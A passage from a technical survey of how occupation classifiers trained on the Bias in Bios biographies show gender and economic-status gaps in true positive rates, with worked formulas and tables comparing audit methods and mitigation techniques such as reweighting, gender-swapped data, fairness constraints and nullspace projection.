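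The correction doesn't work for a cell with one person. The TPR there can only be 0 or 1, so TPR × (1 − TPR) is 0, and the formula estimates zero noise for the noisiest cell in the table. A researcher has to find more people for that cell, merge it with another or leave it unmeasured.

### Real women and men, or swapped pronouns

A TPR gap compares different people. The alternative is to compare each biography with a copy in which the pronouns and titles have the other gender. Chen and colleagues call the first a statistical gap and the second a causal gap:

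statistical gap = TPR(real women) − TPR(real men)

causal gap = TPR(everyone, with female words) − TPR(everyone, with male words).

The two can point in opposite directions. These results are for their bag-of-words classifier, in percentage points, where a positive number favours women:

| Occupation | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | 0.8 |
| Physician | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | 1.3 | −8.8 |

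The physician result is the most reliable because the test set has about 5,000 physicians of each gender. The classifier recognised female physicians more easily than male ones, for reasons unrelated to pronouns. The DJ result could be chance, since the test set has only about 50 female DJs and the margin of error on their true positive rate is about 14 points. The small statistical gap for pastors could also be chance. Causal gaps are less noisy because every biography appears in both versions.

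Causal gaps also tend to be smaller. Chen and colleagues' BERT classifier had an RMS gap of 7.5 points between real women and men, but only 1.5 points between gender-swapped versions of the same biographies. The swap changes only explicit gender indicators, so the causal gap leaves out the effects of proxies and differences in the work. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.3 points for bag of words, because Chen and colleagues kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the job title, which raised accuracy to 95.6%.

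Testing a remedy only by swapping pronouns can therefore make it look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on both the original and pronoun-swapped versions of every biography, the causal gap fell to 0.14 points, but the statistical gap was still 6.5 points.

### Weighing accuracy against fairness

Most methods for reducing gaps have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so each method produces a range of models. A method's accuracy-fairness curve plots the accuracy and fairness of these models, keeping only those that no other setting beats on both. Researchers usually compare two methods by picking one model from each curve.

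One way to score a model is its distance to the optimum, the point where accuracy and fairness are both 100%:

distance = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²].

The unmitigated model in *Fair Enough* had an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness score of about 58% on the four groups, so its distance is about 46.

Han and colleagues compared four methods on Bias in Bios. INLP deletes group information from the text representations, while ADV, DADV and A-ADV are versions of adversarial training, which penalises representations that reveal the group. They used seven rules to pick a model from each method's curve, based on the development data, then measured its distance on the test data:

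| Rule for picking the model | Best method | Distance | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | A-ADV | 36.9 | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| Highest accuracy | INLP | 41.9 | 81.4% | 62.4% |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | A-ADV | 39.5 | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | A-ADV | 39.0 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Highest fairness | DADV | 39.9 | 61.8% | 88.6% |
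| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | DADV | 40.4 | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | ADV | 41.2 | 79.1% | 64.5% |

Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule after seeing the results. Some of these first places may also be due to chance. Under the first rule, A-ADV beats DADV by one point of distance, but the fairness of both varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

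Picking the model with the highest fairness can give absurd results. For INLP, the model chosen this way had perfect fairness on the test data but an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up almost exactly that share of the biographies, so the model probably labels everyone a professor. Its TPR would then be 100% for professors and 0% for every other occupation in all four groups, so there would be no gaps between groups.

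A model's distance from the optimum also depends on how researchers combine the groups. If Han and colleagues averaged the four groups' differences from the overall TPR instead of adding them, every fairness gap would be a quarter of its size and accuracy would largely determine the distance. The A-ADV model in the first row would then be 30.8 from the optimum and the INLP model in the second row would be 20.8, reversing their order.

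To avoid an arbitrary choice of model, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under the whole curve. On this measure, where higher is better, DADV scores 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. The area includes models that nobody would use, such as one that labels everyone a professor, so Han and colleagues also suggest limiting it to an acceptable range, for instance accuracy above 49%. DADV's half-point lead over A-ADV is reported without a margin of error. Their curves also cross, so which is better depends on how much accuracy a user is willing to give up.

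### When the group labels are guesses

Researchers often infer people's groups from names, pronouns or places. If the mistakes are random, they mix the groups together and make gaps look smaller. Let a be the share of people labelled women who are women, and b the share of people labelled men who are men. Then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1).

If software guessed the gender of 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, and was right for 95% of each gender, almost a quarter of the people it labeled women would be men. A true gap of 16.5 points would then be measured as 12.5. For economic status, if 38% of the poorer-country labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 6.

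The formula assumes that mislabelled people are as easy to classify as the rest of their group, which may not hold if the software infers gender from the biography itself. It would tend to label women with masculine-sounding biographies as men, and in male-dominated jobs these are the women classifiers recognise best. The remaining women would have a lower TPR than women overall, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

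*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies this problem for gaps in false negative rates, which are the same size as TPR gaps. It uses estimated probabilities of group membership, such as the probability of a person's race given their surname and address. The size and direction of the error depend on whether the outcome is still related to the true group after accounting for the estimated probability. This relationship is usually unknown, so the paper derives an upper limit on the error from a range of plausible values. In its simulations, fairly modest ranges covered the true error. A larger sample reduces random noise but does not correct the labelling mistakes.

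### Pooled audits

Combining different jobs before comparing groups can hide gaps entirely. The clearest recent evidence concerns race and selection rates, not gender or true positive rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had screened all the applicants with online games and recommended some of them.

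US regulators use a "four-fifths" benchmark, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the benchmark. But of the 772 individual positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, 17.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

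Some of those failures could be due to chance, because hundreds of positions were tested. After a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%, 10.6% of positions still failed, and these received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Even grouping the positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of these failures, since only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8.

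Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so its average across jobs looks fair. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would do the work, so their ratios can't show whether pymetrics missed qualified people. They also expect that they undercounted the problem, because most applicants did not state their race and the test excluded positions where too few did.

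An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency found a similar pattern for gender. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But staff who used the agency's search software shortlisted women less often for some kinds of job:

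| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The salary is for the job rather than the candidate, so these figures provide no evidence about candidates' own class. The data also lack gender for 24% of records and contain nothing on skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the software's effect from the staff's.

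The measured gap also depends on when the audit is done. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between women and men fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over those years, shortlisting rates roughly halved, from about 18% to 9%, possibly because there were more applications per vacancy. The lower rates alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, even if the ratio between women's and men's rates had not changed.

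## Mitigation by rebalancing data or constraining training

Developers who find a gap in their classifier's error rates can change the training data or the training objective. On Bias in Bios, the more successful methods cut the RMS gap between women and men by a quarter to a half, usually with some loss of accuracy, but none eliminates it. The evidence on economic status comes from one small experiment with nurses and surgeons.

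### Reweighting and downsampling

Reweighting keeps every biography but makes mistakes on some of them count for more during training. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compare several targets, including the two described earlier: conditional balance (within each occupation) and joint balance (across all cells). If n(y, g) is the number of biographies in a cell, n(y) the number in the occupation, n the total and K the number of cells, then

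conditional weight = n(y) / [2 × n(y, g)]

joint weight = n / [K × n(y, g)].

For nurses and surgeons alone, the published training counts give these weights:

| Cell | Biographies | Conditional weight | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 11,189 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Male nurses | 1,127 | 5.46 | 4.69 |
| Female surgeons | 1,308 | 3.38 | 4.04 |
| Male surgeons | 7,521 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Under either scheme, women make up half of the weighted nurses and half of the weighted surgeons, so the likelihood ratio of "she" falls from 6.13 to 1. Without weights, the classifier labels a female surgeon correctly only if the rest of her text favours surgeon by more than 8.6 to 1. Conditional weights lower this threshold to 1.4 to 1, the same as for a man, and with joint weights any text that favours surgeon is enough.

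Downsampling reaches the same balance by discarding biographies from the larger cells, which removes most of the dataset. Joint balance cuts all 56 cells to the size of the smallest, the 88 female rappers, leaving 4,928 of about 257,000 biographies. Under conditional balance, the 183 male dietitians set the limit. Matching them with 183 women keeps only 14% of dietitians, and preserving the occupations' relative sizes means cutting every other occupation to 14% too, which leaves about 37,000 biographies.

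Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested both approaches with a small neural network on top of BERT:

| Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal totals of women and men, reweighted | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal totals of women and men, downsampled | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Conditional balance, reweighted | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
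| Conditional balance, downsampled | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint balance, reweighted | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance, downsampled | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Equalising the total numbers of women and men barely changed the gap, as expected if the skew within occupations causes it. Joint balance produced the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by nearly eight points.

The conditional results are harder to explain, because downsampling beat reweighting on both measures even though both methods aim for the same balance and downsampling used a seventh of the data. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites theoretical work showing that resampling works better than reweighting when a model trains on small random batches. A plausible reason is that a heavily weighted example changes the model abruptly whenever it appears in a batch.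 But joint weights, which are far more extreme (52 for a female rapper and 0.11 for a male professor), narrowed the gap much further than conditional weights did.

Both methods fail when a cell is empty, because joint downsampling would leave no data and the weight formula would divide by zero. Nearly empty cells are almost as bad. The labelled data for gender and economic status include about two female rappers from poorer countries, so joint downsampling would keep 224 of 72,578 biographies, and reweighting would give each of those two women's biographies a weight of 324.

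*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that downsampling reduced bias in occupation prediction more than deleting gender words ("scrubbing") did, even though scrubbing removed more gender information. Scrubbing lowered a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying a person's gender from the model's internal representation from 90.7% to 68.8%. Downsampling leaves this information in place but makes it useless for predicting the job. The paper suggests that repeating the rare biographies may work less well because the model keeps seeing the same few people. Baksi and colleagues, by contrast, downsampled biographies that were already scrubbed and saw no change in BERT's gaps.

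### Gender-swapped copies

Developers can also balance the pronouns by adding a copy of each training example with its gender words swapped and its label unchanged. *Small Business Classification By Name* (2020), a paper on predicting a company's trade from its name, gives the example of copying "Alice and Associates Plumbing Ltd" as "Bob and Associates Plumbing Ltd" and keeping the label "Plumber".

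Gender swapping helps when there are too few real examples to balance the data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of 1,100 paralegals and 1,100 attorneys at several chosen levels of gender skew. Bias in Bios has only 173 male paralegals in its training data, so the paper creates the missing biographies by editing the gender in existing ones.

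Edits that swap the gender in a biography can introduce other errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example in which a dictionary of word pairs changed Amy's "Bachelor of Science" to Frank's "Spinster of Science". The paper's alternative, a model that rewrites the text, kept that degree but changed Amy's bachelor's degree in nursing to a master's. An error like this changes the evidence about the person's job as well as their gender.

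*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) raises the more basic objection that swapping leaves other features correlated with gender unchanged. The classifier learns to ignore "she" but can still use differences in how women and men describe their work. This fits the earlier finding by Chen, Ji and Evans that swapped copies did little to narrow the gap between real women and men.

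*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a method meant to change more than the pronouns in a biography. It alters gender in a model's internal representation of the biography and converts the result back into text. Adding the rewritten biographies to the training data slightly improved how accurately a classifier predicted occupations.

Some reported gains from swapping are much larger. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier was right for 98.6% of male examples and 91.3% of female ones. Adding pronoun-swapped sentences reduced the difference to 0.7 points. The paper argues for its own method, in which a language model rewrites the sentences, although that left a difference of 1.9 points. These figures compare overall accuracy by gender, which can hide gaps within occupations.

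### Class weights and margins

The usual remedy for class imbalance is to weight each occupation by the inverse of its size. This multiplies the weights of women and men in an occupation by the same factor, so the likelihood ratio of "she" does not change.

A margin loss is a more refined remedy. It requires the correct occupation's score to beat the others by a set margin, which is larger for rare occupations. If z is the score for each occupation, the loss for a person whose true occupation is y is

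loss = −log [e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ e^(z_j))], summing over the other occupations j,

with Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4).

Here n_y is the occupation's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. Subtracting the margin Δ makes the correct occupation's score look lower than it is, so training continues to raise it. The margin for rappers is about three times the margin for professors, but it is the same for female and male rappers.

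These remedies can widen the gap between groups. When one class makes up 90% of the data, an unmitigated classifier assigns nearly every doubtful case to it, so it recognises both groups in that class well. Class weights remove this tendency, and more of the doubtful cases then depend on the group cue. The gap narrows in the rare class but widens by more in the common one. The table compares the earlier bell-curve model with the tweet experiments in which Subramanian and colleagues varied the class sizes, both at a skew of 80%. Their remedy combines class weights with the margin loss.

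| Share of the common class | Model: unmitigated | Model: class weights | Tweets: unmitigated | Tweets: class weights and margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33.0 | 33.4 | 38 | 40 |
| 80% | 32.1 | 33.4 | 36 | 39 |
| 90% | 29.4 | 33.4 | 30 | 38 |

All figures are average gaps in percentage points. The remedy widened the gap most where classes were most unequal. The model predicts this pattern, but with a smaller increase. The remedy also raised the F-score at 90% from 0.74 to 0.79, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would prefer it.

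Subramanian and colleagues therefore made three group-aware versions of the margin loss:

- The weighted version gives more weight to smaller cells, but less steeply than the inverse of their size. With the published counts, a male nurse would count 6.3 times as much as a female nurse, compared with 9.9 times under plain inverse weighting.
- The adversarial version penalises the model if a second model can work out the group from its internal representation.
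- The regularised version penalises the distance between each group's average output and the overall average.

On tweets with an 80% skew and equal classes, fairness was 0.61 without mitigation, 0.67 with the weighted version, 0.72 with the adversarial one and 0.93 with the regularised one. F-scores were all between 0.72 and 0.74. For nurses and surgeons, the regularised version again best balanced F-score and fairness, and the weighted version was much fairer than the ordinary loss. The remedies that did not account for gender were the most biased. Class imbalance can't fully explain this, because the two occupations are similar in size.

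A weakness of the regularised version on occupation data is that its formula, as printed, averages over everyone in a group, whatever their true job. This comes closer to demographic parity than to equal TPRs, so the formula would penalise even a perfect classifier.

Deng and colleagues derive margins for a different purpose, which is to make fairness achieved in training carry over to new people. They replace the class size in the margin formula with an adjusted size ñ, which for two groups simplifies to

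1/√ñ = 1/√n + α (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups within the class and α is the importance given to fairness. There are about as many rappers (911) as personal trainers (928), so the ordinary margins are almost identical. With α at 1, the adjusted sizes are 33 and 63, because so few rappers are women, and rappers get a margin 18% larger. The smaller group in each class can also have an extra margin of its own.

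### Penalising differences between groups

The methods so far set weights or margins from counts. Shen and colleagues instead penalise the difference in loss between groups as it arises during training:

total loss = L + λ Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|, summing over all occupations and groups.

L is the ordinary loss, L(y, g) the average loss in one cell, L(y) the average loss in the occupation, and λ the penalty's strength. The average loss in a cell is roughly the negative logarithm of its TPR, so equalising losses tends to equalise TPRs. In effect, the penalty gives more weight to the gender that currently has the higher average loss in an occupation and less to the other. A second version compares each cell's loss with the overall loss L instead of L(y), which also pushes the occupations towards equal performance.

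FairBatch, another method in the comparison, changes how often each cell appears in the training batches. If the model recognises too few female surgeons, the next batches contain more of them. Shen and colleagues report these results for all 28 occupations. Macro F1 combines precision and TPR and counts every occupation equally, however rare.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
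| Unmitigated | 82.2% | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| Downsampling | 78.5% | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Reweighting | 76.2% | 69.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 81.8% | 75.1 | 10.8 |
| Penalty within occupations | 81.5% | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Penalty against overall loss | 81.7% | 75.1 | 12.7 |

FairBatch offers the best trade-off of these methods, removing over a third of the gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. Downsampling and reweighting narrow the gap further but reduce accuracy much more, especially for rare occupations. The researchers chose penalty settings that kept accuracy close to the best achievable, so other settings might have narrowed the gap further.

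On the tweets, by contrast, reweighting cut the gap from 40.2 to 14.7 points and raised the F-score from 72.1 to 76.2. Shen and colleagues suggest that mitigation stops the model from relying too much on the group. A simpler explanation is that the tweet test set is balanced, so a cue learned from skewed training data only misleads the classifier. The biography test set has the same skew as the training set, so ignoring "she" lowers accuracy there.

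*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, in a simple model, requiring equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier when the training data under-represent a disadvantaged group. Reweighting achieves this in only some of the cases studied. The benefit depends on the training data misrepresenting the population. If few surgeons really are women, a fairness requirement will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

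### Constraints on gender and economic status

A penalty makes unequal treatment expensive, whereas a constraint sets a limit on it. In their study of gender and economic status, Subramanian and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss subject to

γ_g |TPR_g − TPR| ≤ ν for every group g,

where TPR is the overall rate, ν is the largest deviation allowed, and γ_g can make the limit stricter for groups that are rare in the occupation. Training can't enforce this directly, because a TPR counts people and so jumps by whole steps as the model changes. The researchers use Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into an adjustable price:

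L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + Σ λ_g ψ_g.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ψ_g for the amount by which group g exceeds its limit, and λ_g for the penalty per unit of that excess. Training alternates between adjusting the model to lower the total with the penalties held fixed and raising the penalty for any group still over its limit. If the classifier keeps missing male nurses, their penalty rises until it outweighs the accuracy gained by ignoring them.

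In the test on nurses and surgeons, the constraints applied to the four single-attribute groups, to the four combinations of gender and economic status, or to all eight. For comparison, the researchers used nullspace projection, which removes group information from the text representation. They picked the fairest version of each method that gave up at most 5% of its performance on the development data. The deviations are differences from the overall TPR across all eight groups:

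| Method | F1 | Largest deviation | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| Nullspace projection, single attributes | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| Nullspace projection, combinations | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| Nullspace projection, all eight | 0.917 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
| Constraints, single attributes | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| Constraints, combinations | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
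| Constraints, all eight | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 |

Constraints on single attributes cut the largest deviation by more than half while barely lowering F1. Adding constraints on combinations of attributes did not improve the results further. Subramanian and colleagues explain that constraints already regulate each group's performance directly, so constraining finer groups adds little. If most of the disparity was between women and men, equalising those two groups would also have helped women and men from poorer countries.

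Small sample sizes are probably another reason. Based on the reported shares, the training data had about 25 male nurses from poorer countries and the development data had about three. A model can satisfy a constraint on 25 people by memorising them, and three people are too few to show whether it has done so. The test set had about ten, so one more mistake would change that group's TPR by ten points, more than the difference between 0.134 and 0.225.

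Constraining combinations of attributes did help in the study's other task, detecting hate speech, which involved four attributes. The largest deviation was 0.338 without mitigation, 0.230 with constraints on single attributes, and 0.135 with constraints on every combination. The occupation result is therefore weak evidence against constraining combinations in general. It also can't show that constraints reduce economic gaps, because the measure combines gender and economic gaps and all of the improvement could be in gender.

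Constraints are also hard to scale up. When Shen and colleagues tried the same method on all 28 occupations, training did not converge, so they left it out of their results.

### Training without group labels

Most of these methods need to know everyone's gender during training. Employers may not have that information, and anti-discrimination law may restrict its use even for reducing bias. *What's in a Name?* uses people's names instead. Word embeddings of names reflect gender, race and nationality, so the method penalises any connection between a person's name and the probability that the classifier gives to their true occupation. For each occupation, it computes

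l = average of (p − mean p) × (e − mean e),

where p is that probability and e is the list of numbers representing the name. The penalty is the average size of l over all occupations. A variant sorts the names into 12 clusters and penalises differences between the clusters. The classifier never receives the name as input, so nobody has to supply one when using it.

The penalty had only a small effect on biographies. Its best setting reduced the RMS gender gap from 17.3 to 16.5 points and the race gap from 5.1 to 4.7. Deleting names and pronouns lowered the gender gap much further, to 11.1 points, and adding the penalty then lowered it only to 10.7. Overfitting seems to have been the main obstacle. With a vocabulary of over 11,000 words, the model could satisfy the penalty on its training data, where the gap fell to 5 points, without narrowing the gap for new people.

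When the task was to predict high incomes from US census data, a similar penalty cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points. But those records have no names, so the researchers assigned each person an invented one based on their recorded race and gender. These names tracked race and gender more closely than real names do. Because names also reflect nationality, the method might narrow gaps between richer and poorer countries, but the experiments measured only race and gender gaps.

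Other methods are designed to identify the people a model classifies poorly. The simplest gives less weight to examples the model already classifies easily, in the hope that the hard ones include most of the disadvantaged group. Focal loss does this, and it was among the most biased methods in Subramanian and colleagues' nurse and surgeon experiment. Difficulty is a poor proxy for group membership, since a man with a vague biography is also hard to classify.

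In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) train a second model to predict whether the main model will succeed on each example. When it predicts success, they take this as a sign that the main model is using a shortcut, such as matching "she" with "nurse", and give that example less weight in training. They report that this reduced bias in occupation classification about as well as methods that use group labels, and sometimes better.

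### Which methods hold up as the data change

A method that works on one dataset may fail on another with a different mix of people. Han and colleagues tested this by running eight methods on tweets and biographies while varying the skew and the class sizes:

| Data | Held up best | Held up worst |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, skew varies | Nearly all methods | Nullspace projection |
| Tweets, class sizes vary | Reweighting, penalty against overall loss | Most others, which lost accuracy |
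| Biographies, skew and class sizes vary | Penalty against overall loss | FairBatch |
| Biographies, only skew varies | Adversarial training | Downsampling (accuracy), nullspace projection (fairness) |

The penalty against overall loss did best on biographies when both imbalances were present, because it corrects both. When only the skew varied, the version that compares groups within occupations was fairer. FairBatch crashed in the most extreme settings because some cells were nearly empty. In a test on rating the sentiment of Facebook posts, downsampling left so little data that the model's predictions did not correlate with the true ratings. Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting.

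Tuning also affects how the methods rank. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training did not reduce the gap (16.8 points, compared with 16.7 without it), but in *Balancing out Bias* it reduced the gap from 16.0 to 12.7 points on the same task. Both teams note that later work got better results from adversarial training and nullspace projection by trying more settings.

Mitigation methods should be compared with an unmitigated model that has been tuned just as carefully. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, thoroughly tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets and then compared it with a range of mitigation methods, many of which did not reliably beat it. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's weights) and its learning rate affected fairness considerably, while the depth of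 the network mattered less. Combining several kinds of altered training images gave the most dependable improvement. Gender-swapped biographies are a loose equivalent for text, but how well they would work can't be judged from an image benchmark.

Recent tests on Bias in Bios leave many questions unanswered. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to a model's representation, reports competitive accuracy and the best demographic parity among the methods it compares. As noted earlier, demographic parity is the wrong target for occupations with real gender differences.

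*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compares debiasing methods for Llama 3.1, a language model prompted to predict occupations. Without mitigation, its accuracy was 72.4% and its RMS gap was 28.5 points. Four existing methods gave accuracies of 72.3% to 77.1% and gaps of 25.9 to 30.4 points, and the most accurate method had the widest gap. The paper's own method reduced bias more than these four did. The researchers used a reduced version of the dataset, so small cells probably inflate all the gaps.

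### Making the better-off group worse off

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses. For example, the bag-of-words classifier would satisfy equal opportunity for surgeons if its TPR for men fell from 71% to the women's 54.5%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object most to cases in which one group's loss does nothing for the other and only makes two numbers match. They argue that levelling down harms people needlessly and defeats the purpose of fairness research, which is to help disadvantaged groups.

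*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) tested mitigation methods on intersectional groups in text and image data. For true positive rate, every method levelled down on at least one dataset, and nullspace projection did so on two, hate speech and anxiety.

Results on tabular data, such as income and credit records, look more like a trade-off between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's TPR rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Larger improvements in fairness came with larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the advantaged group. Applying the leading method only to the disadvantaged group still helped that group, without any loss to the advantaged group. This requires knowing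 each person's group at the time of the decision. It would also be awkward for occupations, because the disadvantaged group varies from one to another, with women disadvantaged among surgeons and men among nurses.

The best evidence for biographies comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested the two halves of their within-occupation penalty separately. Increasing only the worse-off gender's weight cut the RMS gap from 16.7 to 9.0 points. Reducing only the better-off gender's weight widened the gap to 19.2 points and lowered macro F1 from 76 to 53. They don't report TPRs by gender, so men in some occupations may still have lost out under the first half.

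Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid if the text stays the same. In the earlier bell-curve example with two equally common occupations, balancing an 80% skew lowers TPR from 95% to 84% for the majority gender in each occupation and raises it from 62% to 84% for the minority. Female surgeons gain 22 points but female nurses lose 11, so much of the loss falls on other women. Because most women in the example are nurses, accuracy for women as a whole drops from 89% to 84%, and the same happens to men.

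This complicates the standard of "fairness without harm" that Tan and colleagues propose, under which no group may do worse than it would with a well-tuned unmitigated model. Balancing lowers accuracy for both women and men, so it fails the standard for both, although it closes a 33-point gap in each occupation. When the groups are the four combinations of gender and occupation, balancing helps the two rarest and harms the other two.

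Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A developer could require a TPR of at least 70% for every gender in every occupation, instead of limiting the difference between genders as constrained training does. The bag-of-words classifier would then have to identify more female surgeons, and missing more male ones would not help it meet the minimum. It would probably also label more female nurses and physicians as surgeons, so the developer would need to decide how many of those errors to accept.

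## Mitigation by removing group information or adjusting decisions

A developer can try to hide gender from the classifier or adjust its decisions afterwards. On Bias in Bios, hiding gender has cut the RMS gap by about half at best, usually with some loss of accuracy. Separate cutoffs for women and men can close the gap, but they require knowing each person's gender and don't change how the classifier ranks people of the same gender. Nearly all of this evidence concerns gender.

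### Nullspace projection

Many text classifiers turn a biography into a list of numbers, its representation, and then apply a linear model to predict the occupation. Nullspace projection, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, removes whatever a linear model could use to predict gender from the representation:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It has a list of weights w and gives each biography x the score w·x (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). A positive score means "woman".
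2. Subtract the part of each biography that lies along w, so that x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w. Every biography now has a score of zero.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the changed biographies and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

Suppose each biography is two numbers and the first gender classifier has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A woman's biography at (3, 1) scores 2.6, and a man's at (−1, −2) scores −2.2. The subtraction moves the woman's to (1.44, −1.08) and the man's to (0.32, −0.24), where both score zero. All biographies end up on a single line, the old boundary between predicted women and predicted men. But they are still at different points on that line, and women's may tend to be nearer one end. Removing the direction along the line as well would put every biography at the same point and erase all information about occupation along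 with gender.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can lose many before this happens. Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 rounds for bag of words, 150 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT. Gender can be unpredictable in the dataset as a whole but still predictable among nurses, so they trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. They then trained the occupation classifier on the projected biographies:

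| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

The TPR gaps also became less correlated with the share of women in each occupation. For word embeddings, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns. The higher accuracy for bag of words is surprising, since removing information usually makes a classifier worse, but the projection may have reduced overfitting.

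Projection lowers accuracy more when the data are more skewed. In an experiment with happy and sad tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. At 50%, projection narrowed the gap from 19 to 16 points and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. At 80%, the gap narrowed from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. That is below the 76% the classifier reached on unskewed data before projection, so projection must have removed useful information about sentiment along with information about dialect.

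Projection also leaves nonlinear traces of gender. In a test on word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a word's gender association from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still managed 85%. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, therefore use a neural network as the gender predictor. If f(x) is the network's log-odds that a biography is a woman's, and ∇f(x) is the direction in which f rises fastest, each step replaces x with

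x′ = x − [f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²] ∇f(x).

This moves the biography towards the point where the network assigns both genders equal probability. For a linear predictor, it is the same as nullspace projection.

Projecting out several attributes removes dimensions faster. When Subramanian and colleagues removed one direction for each of the 80 groups in their hate speech data, performance collapsed after four rounds. Removing only the main direction that the group predictors shared worked better. For nurses and surgeons, constrained training still narrowed the gaps across gender and country wealth more than projection did.

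### A single projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-chosen projection of word embeddings hid gender from linear models about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved an exact condition. If women and men have the same average representation, no linear model trained with a standard (convex) loss can predict gender better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear model can. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

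x′ = x − [u·(x − μ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ).

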